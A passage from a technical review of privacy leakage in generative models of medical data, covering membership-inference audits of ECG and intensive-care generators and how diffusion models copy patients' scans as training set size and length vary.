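| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | 0.2114 | 0.2145 | 0.2846 | 0.2015 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | −3.09 | −1.29 | −4.59 | −2.51 |
| Average error in correlations between leads | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.267 | 0.042 |
| Membership inference risk | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.0036 | 0.0081 |
| Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy | 0.0047 | 0.0178 | 0.0026 | −0.0009 |

RMSE and the signal-to-noise ratio compare synthetic and real signals point by point, which is a poor way to judge a model meant to generate new patients. The ratio compares the power of the real signal with the power of the error. If two ECGs are unrelated but equally strong, and both are centred on zero, the error has twice the power of the signal and the ratio is −3.01 decibels. The original model scored −3.09, about the same as an unrelated ECG would. A flat line would score 0, higher than all four models.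 Weaker traces can also lower RMSE, so MIDT-ECG's 5% reduction is not much evidence of realism.

The correlations between leads are better evidence. Real leads constrain one another (lead III, for example, equals lead II minus lead I), and a cardiologist would notice if synthetic leads did not fit together. MIDT-ECG cut the average error in these correlations from 0.140 to 0.042, and the worst error for any pair of leads from 0.491 to 0.108.

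This kind of improvement also need not reduce privacy. With 17,441 recordings, the sampling error in a correlation should be below 0.01. The original model's error was many times larger, so it had failed to learn a population-wide pattern that was clear in the training data. A better loss could correct that without relying on any one patient's details.

### Whether leakage fell

Sahoo and colleagues report that adding the spectrogram loss improved fidelity and both privacy scores, but the evidence that privacy itself improved is weak.

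The paper reports that MIDT-ECG had the lowest membership inference risk, but its table shows lower risk for both of the other new versions. The version given the patient's sex had the lowest risk, 0.0036, but also the worst RMSE and the worst correlations between leads. Among the three new versions, membership inference risk rises as RMSE improves.

The differences are also tiny, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. Membership risk fell by 0.0018, or about four recordings if the score is a share of a sample the size of the test set. The nearest-neighbour figure appears to be the gap between the scores for training and holdout patients, so zero is ideal. In a sample the size of the test set, chance alone could move this gap by about 0.01, nearly twice the reported improvement.

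The team used only these two privacy measures and did not try shadow-model attacks or attacks with access to the model. They write that membership risk rose significantly without "privacy-aware training", but they don't describe any such training or give the figures. The text and the table also give different results for fidelity. According to the text, removing the spectrogram loss raised the error in correlations between leads by 45%, but in the table the error more than triples.

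The utility results suggest that the model had learned little, which makes its low leakage less impressive. The team trained a classifier to diagnose heart conditions and tested it on real patients, using the AUROC (the same measure as the attack AUC, applied to diagnoses). The classifier scored 0.640 when trained only on synthetic ECGs from MIDT-ECG, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.094, and 0.541 when trained on the original model's ECGs. Training on one fold of real data, about 2,200 recordings, gave 0.901, and adding the synthetic ECGs to that fold raised the score only to 0.902.

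MIDT-ECG therefore appears to improve how the leads fit together, with no sign that leakage increased. The results are too imprecise to show that leakage fell.

### Intensive-care signals and 500 training samples

Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues ran many more attacks in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, but their results cover only privacy and so don't show whether the more realistic generators leaked more.

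The team used the first 48 hours of each intensive-care stay in MIMIC-IV, a US hospital database. Each stay has nine measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and glucose, at ten-minute intervals. The four generators were a GAN (GHOSTS), a language model (HALO), a variational autoencoder (KoVAE) and a diffusion model (Diffusion-TS). The team trained each generator on between 25 and 21,057 stays and produced synthetic stays for the attacks.

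Some attacks used only the synthetic data. Others also used reference data, either from MIMIC-IV patients outside the training set or from eICU, a database covering many other US hospitals. Several attacks worked when the training set was small, and Diffusion-TS was the most vulnerable. Its output was much closer to training patients than to holdout patients, a clear sign of overfitting. Above 500 training samples, every attack on every generator performed at about chance.

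Reference data from eICU worked about as well as reference data from MIMIC-IV. A hospital can't protect its patients just by keeping its remaining records private, because an adversary can use another hospital's records.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that synthetic clinical data can count as anonymous under conditions that a hospital can check. Their case is reasonable within its limits. Most hospitals can supply more than 500 stays, the result held for four very different generators, and it fits the theory that leakage falls as the training set grows. They recommend attacking each new generator before release rather than relying on the number 500, and they expect the apparent safety margin to shrink as attacks improve. They also doubt that differential privacy would help.

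### Attacks that failed on real patients' data

To check that the attacks worked at all, the team ran them on the real training data instead of the synthetic data. The attacks should succeed easily in this test, because the file contains exact copies of every training patient's records and no one else's.

The simple distance attacks passed, with AUCs of 1.00 on the full training set. A version of DOMIAS that estimates densities with a neural network failed, as did a classifier trained to tell synthetic records from reference records.

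The calibrated distance attack also became less effective as the number of training stays grew. Its AUC fell from 0.90 with 250 stays to 0.75 with 1,000, 0.61 with 3,667 and 0.53 with 16,000. This is strange because each training patient's distance to the file was still zero.

A rounding problem would explain it. The attack takes the distance to the nearest reference record, subtracts the distance to the nearest synthetic record, and passes the result through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. If the distances are large, the computer rounds the score to exactly 0 or 1. Every training patient then scores 1, but so does every outsider who is closer to the training data than to the reference data.

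With n training stays and 1,000 reference stays, that happens to an outsider with probability n/(n + 1,000). If ties count as half, the AUC is 1 − n/(2(n + 1,000)). This gives 0.90, 0.75, 0.61 and 0.53 for the four training sizes above, which exactly match the audit. Rounding would also explain why the attack flagged nobody at these sizes when the threshold was the median score.

If this is right, one of the most useful attacks in the audit failed because it had been reduced to a yes-or-no answer about which file was closer, not because intensive-care signals are hard to attack. It would have had the same limitation against the synthetic data, so its near-chance results there are weak evidence that the data doesn't leak.

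Passing the check isn't strong evidence that an attack works well either, because the check only requires finding exact copies. When the team gave the attacks only 80% of the training data, the two DOMIAS variants that had passed lost much of their accuracy. The output of a leaky generator is likely to reveal less about the training data than the attacks were given in that test.

### What else the audit could have missed

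Each stay contains 2,592 numbers, but most of the attacks first compressed these to 40, which keep about 99% of the variance. This makes distances easier to work with but discards fine detail that might distinguish one patient from another.

The earlier formula for traces in accurate averages shows how much this could matter. With 40 independent features, a good attack would have an AUC of about 0.58 for 500 patients and only 0.51 for 21,057, so an adversary who sees 40 numbers per stay should do little better than chance. If all 2,592 numbers were independent, the AUC for 500 patients would be 0.95. But a patient's heart rate at noon is much like the reading ten minutes earlier, so the numbers are far from independent and the true AUC lies somewhere in between. It also depends on how much fine detail a generator reproduces.

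The audit did not include shadow-model attacks or attacks that use the generator's internals. Omitting the latter is reasonable for a hospital that publishes only a data file. The team also attacked the signals separately from the patients' characteristics, such as age and length of stay, but an adversary who had both would presumably combine them.

Finally, the audit trained its generators on a single database. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), which tested patient records rather than signals, shows that the choice of data can matter. Attacks on three generators performed at chance level on MIMIC-IV. On AI-READI, a much smaller diabetes dataset, the same attack had an AUC of 0.601 against the diffusion model EHRDiff, 0.544 against the paper's own generator, RLSyn, and 0.501 against a GAN.

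That comparison also measured utility. On AI-READI, classifiers trained on the synthetic data had AUCs of 0.873 for RLSyn, 0.871 for the diffusion model EHRDiff, and 0.747 for the GAN. The GAN fits the usual trade-off, since it leaked least and was least useful. But RLSyn matched EHRDiff's utility and appeared to leak less, which is the kind of result needed to support a claim that utility and privacy can improve together.

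### A stronger attack, aimed at patients

A long signal gives an adversary many chances to test the same person. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, used this to attack models trained on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record brain activity. The models forecast the next moments of a signal rather than generate synthetic patients, but the attack shows what a determined adversary could do.

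The team cut each person's EEG into 14,881 overlapping windows and trained each model on 20 people. They then trained 64 shadow models. The attack scores each window by comparing the target model's error on it with the errors of shadow models that trained on that window and of shadow models that didn't. It then multiplies the scores for all of a person's windows to predict whether the target model trained on that person's data.

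In all five runs against the more accurate of two forecasting models, all but one version of this attack identified every training patient and flagged no one else. The team had stopped training early to limit overfitting, but the model still overfit considerably, with one measure of its error 60% higher for new people than for training patients.

These conditions strongly favoured the adversary, who had every window from the target's recording, could query the model and knew how the team had trained it. Each run also had only 20 outsiders. The result is consistent with the intensive-care audit, which also found leakage in small training sets. Any threshold for safe training should count patients, because this training set would look large if measured by its almost 300,000 windows, even though they came from only 20 people.

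Having many windows per person can also exaggerate estimates of leakage. *Comparative assessment of synthetic time series generation approaches in healthcare* counts a person as disclosed if any synthetic sample comes within a set distance of any of that person's real samples. Longer recordings offer more chances for an accidental match, so this count needs to be compared with the count for people outside the training set.

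### When there is a right answer to match

Pointwise fidelity is more useful for judging programs that reconstruct real signals. *Reconstructing 12-Lead ECG from 3-Lead ECG using Variational Autoencoder* (2025) describes a program that takes three leads, which a wearable device could record, and fills in the other nine. A diagnostic classifier had an AUROC of 0.833 on the reconstructed ECGs, compared with 0.847 on the original 12 leads and 0.784 on three leads alone.

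Such a program can still leak information about the people it was trained on if it reconstructs their signals better than other people's. Some signals are easy to reconstruct even without training on them, so an adversary can correct for this by comparing the program's error with that of a similar program trained on other data. Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026) found in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models* that this comparison exposed training data that the error alone missed, though they tested it on electricity use.

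Synthetic signals that closely match the originals become a problem when they are supposed to replace them. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting-based Biomedical Time-series Data Synthesis for Open Data and Robust AI*, made synthetic EEGs from recordings of four laboratory animals. For each short segment, a forecasting model receives a stretch of the real recording and predicts what comes next, and the program then joins the predictions. For one animal, a sleep-stage classifier trained only on these synthetic signals was right 91.00% of the time, compared with 90.83% for real signals and 42% for synthetic signals from TimeGAN, a GAN for time series.

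The 91.00% was the best result from 16 forecasting models, and for the other three animals the best synthetic data did no better than real data. Still, these signals were far more useful than MIDT-ECG's were on their own. A likely reason is that each one follows a particular real recording from start to finish.

Lee and colleagues argue that the method protects privacy because the distance to the closest record was never zero and the nearest-neighbour distance ratio was high. They calculated both on only 50 samples per condition. A forecast is almost never exactly right, so the distance would be above zero even if anyone with the original signal could easily recognise the synthetic one. If a hospital used this method on patient data, every training patient would have a synthetic counterpart made from their own signal.

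*REAN* (2026) also starts from individual ECGs, but it alters them to hide who they came from. Classifiers trained in advance to recognise people did no better than chance on the altered ECGs, while another classifier detected abnormal rhythms as well as it had on the originals. The other methods in the comparison did much worse, and two of them left people recognisable 97% and 88% of the time.

The attacker's average loss in identifying people rose from 0.23 to 42.6. Guessing evenly among a million people would give a loss of only about 14, so the attacker was confidently wrong, which is different from having no information. An adversary who trained a new classifier on altered ECGs might learn to undo the change. This is a concern because *REAN* reports that one of the other methods fooled its own identity classifier but not an independent one.

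REAN protects patients from being recognised by their ECGs, but an ECG that nobody can recognise may still carry other information about the patient. REAN's results therefore can't fill the gap in the evidence on MIDT-ECG, which is about whether anyone can tell that a patient's recording was in the training set.

### What a convincing test would need

To show that a change improves both fidelity and privacy, a team could start by training the same generator with and without it, several times each, on the same patients. Repeating this with different numbers of patients would show whether the improvement holds when data are scarce and overfitting is worst. Fidelity should be measured using patients outside the training set. For ECGs, the measures should include the correlations between leads, the variety among patients and the performance of a classifier trained only on synthetic data.

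The privacy test should include calibrated attacks and at least one shadow-model attack, with scores for whole patients as well as single recordings. The testers also need to know how close a copy must be for each attack to detect it. They could hide altered copies of some training recordings in an otherwise harmless file, make the copies less and less exact, and note when the attack stops finding them. This check would have revealed the rounding problem in the intensive-care audit, especially if the testers had also looked for tied scores.

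The number of recordings also limits how precisely an attack can be measured. With PTB-XL's 17,441 training recordings and 2,203 test recordings, chance moves an attack's AUC by about 0.007, and a false positive rate of 0.1% means mistaking only about two test recordings for training recordings. Training on only half of the patients would leave far more unseen recordings for testing the attack, but would reduce fidelity somewhat.

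PTB-XL would also allow a test that neither study ran. It has almost 3,000 more recordings than patients, so some people appear more than once. Researchers could train a generator on one of a person's recordings and give the adversary another. If the attack still worked, removing exact copies from the synthetic data would not be enough to protect that person from someone who had a different recording of their heart, such as a smartwatch trace.

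## When do image generators start copying patients' scans?

In the intensive-care audit, attacks on a diffusion model worked only when it was trained on few patients. Diffusion models trained on scans also copy more when the training set is small, and the length of training matters too. The usual quality scores don't show when copying starts. Copying is easier to check with images, because a radiologist can compare a synthetic scan with a real one.

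### Why a perfectly trained diffusion model copies

Each training step takes a real image a, shrinks its pixel values by a factor s and adds noise. The result is x = s·a + √v·ξ, where ξ is random noise with a variance of one, v sets the amount of noise, and s² = 1 − v. The network receives x and the noise level and estimates ξ, and its loss is the average squared error of that estimate. Together, x, ξ and the noise level determine a, so estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean image.

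The estimate with the lowest squared error is an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x, weighted by how likely each one is. The loss covers only the n training images, so its exact minimiser averages only those. If the loss covered the whole population, the average would include countless images, and the model would generate new ones. The exact minimiser for the training set weights training image aᵢ in proportion to exp(−‖x − s·aᵢ‖²/2v), where ‖x − s·aᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the noisy image and the shrunken training image.

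Suppose the squared distance between two training scans is 100, and the program adds noise to one of them, the original. When v is 0.99, the original typically gets about 1.7 times the weight of the other scan, so the estimate is a blend of the two. When v is 0.5, the ratio is typically about e⁵⁰, or 5 followed by 21 zeros, so the estimate is almost exactly the original.

Generation goes through the same noise levels in reverse. It starts with a blend, settles on one training scan and then removes the remaining noise from it. A diffusion model that minimised its training loss exactly would therefore be the resampling generator described earlier. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025), only a training set that grew exponentially with the number of pixels would prevent this. Yet many diffusion models trained on far fewer images generate new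 ones, so something must stop them from minimising the loss exactly.

### Good images come first and copies later

Bonnaire and colleagues found that, with enough training images, diffusion models generate good images long before training brings them near the minimiser of the training loss. They trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images from each model and measured quality and copying.

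They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which runs real and synthetic images through an image-recognition network and compares the averages and correlations of the features the network extracts. A lower FID is better. They counted a synthetic image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

In a network with 4 million parameters, FID levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size, n, of the training set. Copying began at about 300n steps. The table shows this calculation for three training sets.

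| Training images | Quality levels off (steps) | Copying starts (steps) | Window for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100,000 | 60,000 | none |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,900,000 steps |

With more than about 333 training images, a developer can avoid detectable copying by stopping training in time, without reducing measured image quality. With fewer, the developer has to accept either worse images or some copies.

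These constants don't transfer to scans. The face images were tiny, and the team used a simple training algorithm with a fixed step size. Most developers use Adam, which took far fewer steps to go through both stages when Bonnaire and colleagues tried it on artificial data. A hospital that trained for 300 steps per scan could be well into the copying stage. The pattern is more likely to carry over, because it also appeared with the artificial data and a different kind of network.

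FID stays flat while copying rises, so a developer who tracked only FID would see no reason to stop training. With 1,024 training faces, none of the 10,000 generated images was a copy after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were after 1.62 million. FID does not detect this change well because a set of training images has nearly the right averages and correlations.

### Why more images delay copying

Models with more training images start copying later, and not only because each image is repeated less often. Repetition differs when each step uses a fixed number of images, so Bonnaire and colleagues used every training image in every step, with sets of 128 to 512. Copying still began at a time proportional to the number of images. A model with 512 images therefore made about four times as many passes through its training set before copying began as a model with 128.

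Their explanation is that neural networks learn smooth patterns before sharp ones. The smooth part of the noise estimate is much the same for any sample from the population. The sharp part, which pulls the output towards particular training images, gets more irregular as the number of images grows, so the network takes longer to fit it. They derived the two timescales mathematically for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns, and found that the time needed to learn the population's structure doesn't depend on the number of training images, while the time needed to fit the particular sample grows in proportion to that number.

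Larger networks reach good quality sooner and also start copying sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues compared networks with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, each twice as wide as the one before. Doubling the width halved both times. The smallest training set with a safe window between the two therefore stayed about the same, at least over this range of sizes.

A developer who enlarges a network without shortening its training can therefore cause it to start copying. If training on 1,000 faces lasted 200,000 steps, the middle network would not copy, because it would need 300,000 steps to start. The largest would start at 150,000 steps and copy for the remaining 50,000. A network with too few parameters to store its training images won't copy them however long it trains.

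### The first findings on scans

Researchers first measured copying in diffusion models of medical images in 2023. Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) compared a diffusion model with StyleGAN, a type of GAN, in *Beware of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Medical Images*. They had suspected copying because programs for outlining brain tumours worked as well when trained on a diffusion model's images as when trained on real ones.

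They generated 1,000 images from each model and recorded each one's highest pixel-by-pixel correlation with any training image. The table gives the averages.

| Training set | Diffusion: FID | Diffusion: correlation | StyleGAN: FID | StyleGAN: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, 313 patients | 15.9 | 0.985 | 44.9 | 0.930 |
| Brain MRI, 1,195 patients | 27.5 | 0.957 | 25.3 | 0.919 |
| Chest X-ray, 1,300 images | 57.5 | 0.879 | 54.7 | 0.838 |
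| Chest X-ray, 5,216 images | 53.8 | 0.853 | 33.1 | 0.844 |

The diffusion model's images were closer to the training images than StyleGAN's in all four comparisons, especially when the training set was smaller. The diffusion model had its best FID in the comparison where its images correlated most with the training images. But in the other three, StyleGAN's images were more faithful by FID and correlated less with the training images.

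One possible reason is that a GAN's generator never receives the training images and learns only from the discriminator's scores. How the team built the training set probably also affected the brain results. They cut each patient's scan into slices, so the 23,478 images in the smaller set came from only 313 people, and neighbouring slices look much alike.

Akbar and colleagues set no cut-off for what counts as a copy, so they could not say what share of patients was affected. Pixel correlation also misses copies that are flipped or slightly rotated. To catch these, Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, trained a second network to summarise each scan as 32 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to a scan and its flipped or rotated versions, and different numbers to different scans, so a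 copy's numbers should be close to the original's.

The generators were latent diffusion models, which compress each scan and learn to remove noise from the compressed version. One was trained on 242 cubes of coronary CT, each about 2.5 centimetres across and centred on a plaque in an artery. Two people compared each training cube with its closest synthetic match and judged that the model had copied 59% of the cubes. Another model was trained on 904 knee MRI scans. They checked 150 of its matches and classed 33% as copies.

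### Up to half of the training scans

The same group extended this work in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2025). They generated as many synthetic scans as there were training scans. To set a threshold for copying automatically, they matched each training scan to the most similar scan in a validation set of real scans kept out of training, then took the similarity that only 5% of these matches exceeded. They counted a training scan as copied if it had a synthetic match above that threshold.

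The table gives the results for models built with MONAI, a software library for medical imaging.

| Scans | Training set | Training scans copied | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 cubes | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

When a second model for the three kinds of 3D scan is included, the averages were 37.2% of training scans and 68.7% of synthetic scans. The resampling generator would reproduce about 63% of its training set in a file of this size, so the knee model was not far from that extreme.

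The threshold makes some of these figures too high. The knee validation set had only 226 scans, and a set of 904 is likely to contain a closer match by chance. Even a perfect generator could have exceeded the threshold for up to 19% of the training scans. When a person labelled 100 knee pairs by eye, the method had caught every copy but also flagged 14.5% of the pairs that were not copies. Correcting for this lowers the 48.2% to about 39%. For the brain scans and X-rays, the two sets were the same size, and the false alarm rates on scans outside the training set were only 2.2% and 5.9%.

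The share of patients who had data copied may be higher than the coronary figure of 40.5%, because the 242 cubes came from 51 people, or nearly five each. If the model copied each cube independently with that probability, about nine in ten patients would have had at least one cube copied.

Copying isn't confined to diffusion models, and the type of generator alone doesn't determine how much it will copy. An autoregressive model copied between 40% and 58% of the training scans in the three 3D datasets. On chest X-rays, radiologists rated a GAN's images close to the diffusion model's, and the team found no copies beyond the expected false alarms. However, in *SoK*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models generally offered a better balance between usefulness and membership risk than GANs or VAEs, in tests on faces, skin conditions and chest X-rays.

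### More scans, more steps

Dar and colleagues also varied the number of chest X-rays while keeping the number of passes through the training set the same. With 5,000 X-rays, the model copied about 2,700 of them, or 54%. With 20,000, it copied about 3,500, or nearly 18%. A larger training set therefore lowered each patient's risk but exposed more people in total.

When they fixed the number of training steps instead, the model trained on 20,000 X-rays copied only 5.7%. Bonnaire and colleagues' results would predict this difference. If each step uses the same number of images, 300n steps gives the same number of passes through the training set whatever its size, so a model trained on a larger set gets just as far into the copying stage. When the number of steps is fixed, a larger set gets fewer passes, so the model doesn't get as far.

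Training on altered versions of each scan works a little like having more scans. When the team randomly flipped the X-rays and rotated them by up to five degrees, copying fell from 32.6% to 5.6%. On coronary CT, it fell only from 40.5% to 36.0%. On brain MRI, the altered training data made the synthetic scans look unrealistic.

Network size had a less clear effect. The smallest models copied less than the medium ones on every dataset except coronary CT. The largest copied about as much as the medium ones, probably because both had trained long enough to copy whatever they could.

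Copying kept rising with the number of training steps in all four datasets. On chest X-rays, FID stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, but the main model trained for 200,000. FID also flattened in the experiment with faces, but here it is weaker evidence that the images had stopped improving, because FID was a poor measure of these scans' quality. Two brain MRI models had similar FIDs, although radiologists found one much better.

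### Stopping in time

In the experiments with faces, the loss on held-out images began to rise above the loss on training images some time before the first copies appeared. Stopping training when the two losses separated would have avoided the copies. A hospital can apply the same stopping rule if it keeps all scans from some patients out of the training set.

Dar and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They cite earlier work in which memorisation of some examples increased while the held-out loss was still falling. The two positions are compatible, because the average loss can fall while the model memorises a few unusual scans. Even if a test finds no copies among 10,000 generated images, the true copying rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30 copies in 100,000 images.

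Stopping before the first copies doesn't rule out membership inference either, since an adversary can already exploit a gap between the two losses.

### Chest X-rays generated from text

Many image generators take a written prompt, and a very specific prompt may make the generator reproduce a particular training image. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (Dutt, 2025) looked for such prompts in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with text from radiologists' reports. It used RadEdit, an existing generator trained on this and other collections.

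Dutt scored each prompt by how much it changed the model's noise estimate compared with an empty prompt. If a model has memorised a prompt's image, the text should largely determine the output, whatever random noise the model starts from. The highest-scoring 1% of prompts tended to contain a row of underscores, which the publishers of MIMIC-CXR had put in place of names, dates and other identifying details. In those prompts, the underscores contributed more to the score than any word did.

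Dutt didn't match any synthetic X-ray to a training X-ray, so the study doesn't show that removing names helped the model to copy patients. The 1% cut-off would have labelled some prompts as memorised in any model. The underscores also appear in 21,373 different prompts, so they can't identify one patient on their own.

Deleting or replacing the underscores in the prompts barely changed the results. The average distance between 50 X-rays from the same prompt rose from 0.38 to between 0.42 and 0.45. Dutt concludes that developers need to fix the problem during training, but the underscores may not have been the main reason the images looked alike. The results are a reason to check these prompts for copies, but they don't establish that the model copied any patient's scan.

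### A few dozen scans

Rare-disease researchers may have far fewer scans than any of these datasets contain. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (June 2026), Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on ten images per category. That came to 40 retinal scans and 110 abdominal CT images, all shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels.

One study measured leakage by training each of three models twice, once with a single image from one category and once with none from that category. It compared how densely the two sets of synthetic images clustered around that single image. All three models leaked when trained without protective noise.

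On abdominal CT, the VAE and the diffusion model each had an FID of about 50, compared with about 175 for the GAN. Classifiers trained on images from the VAE or the diffusion model were about 60% accurate. On the retinal scans, classifiers did little better than chance, whichever model generated their training images. A small training set therefore led to leakage without guaranteeing useful images.

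The team then added noise during training. On abdominal CT, the VAE's measured leakage fell to about zero at a noise level of 0.05, but its images also deteriorated fastest. The GAN and the diffusion model needed about 0.15. The GAN's image quality fell least, perhaps because the team added noise only to its discriminator.

When Arroyo Galende and colleagues trained the GAN on handwritten digits, moderate noise reduced leakage and raised classifier accuracy from 0.40 to about 0.50, because it stopped the GAN from producing only a few kinds of digit. This result goes against their claim that improving fidelity, privacy or utility necessarily makes at least one of the others worse. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, since the leakage measure used one image per dataset and three training runs per setting.

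### Ten thousand slices from 149 patients

*Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used lung CT slices from tuberculosis patients. In one task, teams received 10,000 slices from a GAN and had to identify which of 2,140 real slices had been in its training set. All the official entries were right between 46% and 49% of the time.

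The organisers suggest that the GAN may have left no easily detectable traces, which may be true. But with 2,140 slices, chance alone would not easily produce a result as far below half as 46%. The labelled examples that teams learned from probably differed from the test slices in some way that misled the teams, so their failure is weaker evidence of privacy.

In another task, teams trained their own generators on 10,000 slices from 149 patients. The organisers compared the output with slices from these patients and from others whose data no team had seen. The attack AUCs below are derived from the leakage scores the organisers published. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. The FID values here use a network trained on CT, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

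| Generator | FID | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 0.339 | 0.80 |
| Flow matching with differentially private training | 0.329 | 0.69 |
| StyleGAN2 | 1.208 | 0.68 |
| Small GAN designed for privacy | 3.236 | 0.59 |

Generators that made better images leaked more, but private training reduced the flow-matching model's leakage and slightly improved its FID. The team that built the model thinks that limiting each example's influence on training also limited overfitting. An AUC of 0.80 from a simple distance attack is high for 10,000 images, but 149 patients is a small training set.

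Andrei and colleagues also report near-complete leakage of patients' identities, which their test can't establish. They assigned each of 5,000 synthetic slices to the most similar training patient and counted how many patients received at least one. With about 34 synthetic slices per patient, nearly every patient could receive one even if the generator had leaked nothing. To show leakage, they needed to compare this count with the same count for patients outside the training set.

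Not every recent generator detectably copies its training images. *CRAFT* (2026) adapts existing image generators to medical images, and none of its outputs scored above 0.95 against any training image on the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images look. Its outputs were about as close to held-out images as to training images. However, the check on chest X-rays used 200 generated images, and a generator that copied 1% of the time would have a 13% chance of producing no copies in 200. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), nobody has yet measured the risk for synthetic images of skin lesions.

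### When healthy anatomy looks alike

Two healthy chests can look much the same on an X-ray. In one subset of MIMIC-CXR, 2,337 images share a caption that describes no acute abnormality in the heart or lungs. A synthetic X-ray made from that caption will resemble many of them without being a copy of any.

Copy tests developed for photographs can also miss copies. Bonnaire and colleagues' test counts a generated image as a copy only if it is much closer to the nearest training image than to the second nearest. If the training set contains neighbouring slices from the same patient, a slightly blurred copy of one slice may be almost as close to the other, and the test would miss it.

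*Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of copying based on anatomy. In an exact duplicate, every structure in the real scan appears in the synthetic one with the same position, shape and size, although the image may be blurred. In a near-duplicate, some regions differ but the overall anatomy is still recognisably the same. Three experts applied this definition to 8,780 pairs of brain MRI slices, which the team used to test an automatic detector. The team made the generator copy on purpose, by duplicating training images and putting an image number in each prompt, so its copying rate is weak evidence of how often generators copy in ordinary practice.

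Experts can disagree even when they use similar categories. Dar and colleagues asked two radiologists to grade 25 brain scans that their method had flagged as copies. One classed none as exact copies and 22 as copies with small structural differences. The other classed 12 as exact and 12 as having small differences. Both classed nearly all the scans as copies of some kind, but counting only exact copies would give a rate of 0% from the first radiologist's grades and 48% from the second's.

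Comparing with held-out patients avoids some of this difficulty, but it can show only that the generator leaks, not which close matches are copies.

### Whether a copy identifies someone

A copied scan has no name on it, so an adversary needs something to link it to a person. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a user who asks a generator for an ordinary brain MRI and receives a near replica of a real patient's scan. The user wouldn't know whose scan it was, or even that it was real, but someone with another scan of the same patient might recognize it.

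Real scans of the same person can be linked to each other. Dar and colleagues cite a program that recognised two chest X-rays as the same person's even when the person's condition had changed between X-rays. Scardace and colleagues cite work that matched brain scans to people with 100% accuracy. A hospital employee or an insurer with a patient's old scan could therefore try to find its counterpart in a synthetic dataset.

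It is less clear whether this would work on copies. Those that Dar and colleagues found had the larger anatomy right but often lacked small vessels and foreign objects. A copied brain scan might still show the folds clearly enough to identify someone. A 2.5-centimetre cube of coronary artery contains much less to recognise, so patients in that dataset may not be the most at risk of being identified, even though it had some of the closest copies.

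An adversary may not need a second scan to identify a patient if the copy shows something unusual. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the example of a swallowed ring. Someone who had heard about the ring could search the synthetic X-rays for it and then see what else the scan revealed about the patient.

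## Are rare patients exposed even when average leakage is low?

If only one patient in the training data has a rare disease, anything the generator learns about the disease is also information about that patient. Scores averaged over the whole cohort barely change whether the generator copies that patient or leaves them out.

### Why a single example can be worth memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why image and text classifiers often work best when they fit even their most unusual training examples. The theory treats the population as a mixture of many groups, most of them small. In a training set of n examples, a group with about 1/n of the population will often appear exactly once. Learning the label of that one example improves predictions for the whole group.

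A group that appears once in the training data may be common enough that memorising its label helps, or it may be far rarer and have appeared by luck, in which case memorising its label barely helps. The program cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorise both or do badly on the groups where memorising would have helped.

Failing to fit rare examples can raise a model's error rate substantially. Feldman considers 50,000 groups whose frequencies fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their groups, and a model that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

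*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites later experiments on images and text that support the theory, but says it is unclear how closely the theory's mathematical settings resemble typical datasets. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

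Feldman's theorem concerns only how classifiers memorise labels. A classifier that has memorised a rare patient's diagnosis reveals it to someone who can already supply the rest of the record. A generator under the same pressure to memorise could disclose much more, because it has to produce the record itself.

### One patient in a cohort of 1,000

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and only one of them has a certain rare disease. Generator A never produces a record with the disease. Generator B produces one in every 1,000 draws, and that record also has the real patient's other features. The hospital publishes 1,000 synthetic records.

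A neighbour knows the man has the disease and searches the file for it. The neighbour doesn't know whether any of the other 999 patients has it, so what the neighbour can infer from a match depends on how common the disease is in the population. The table gives the results for generator B.

| Frequency in the population | Chance of a match if the man took part | Chance of a match if he did not |
|---|---|---|
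| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.06% |

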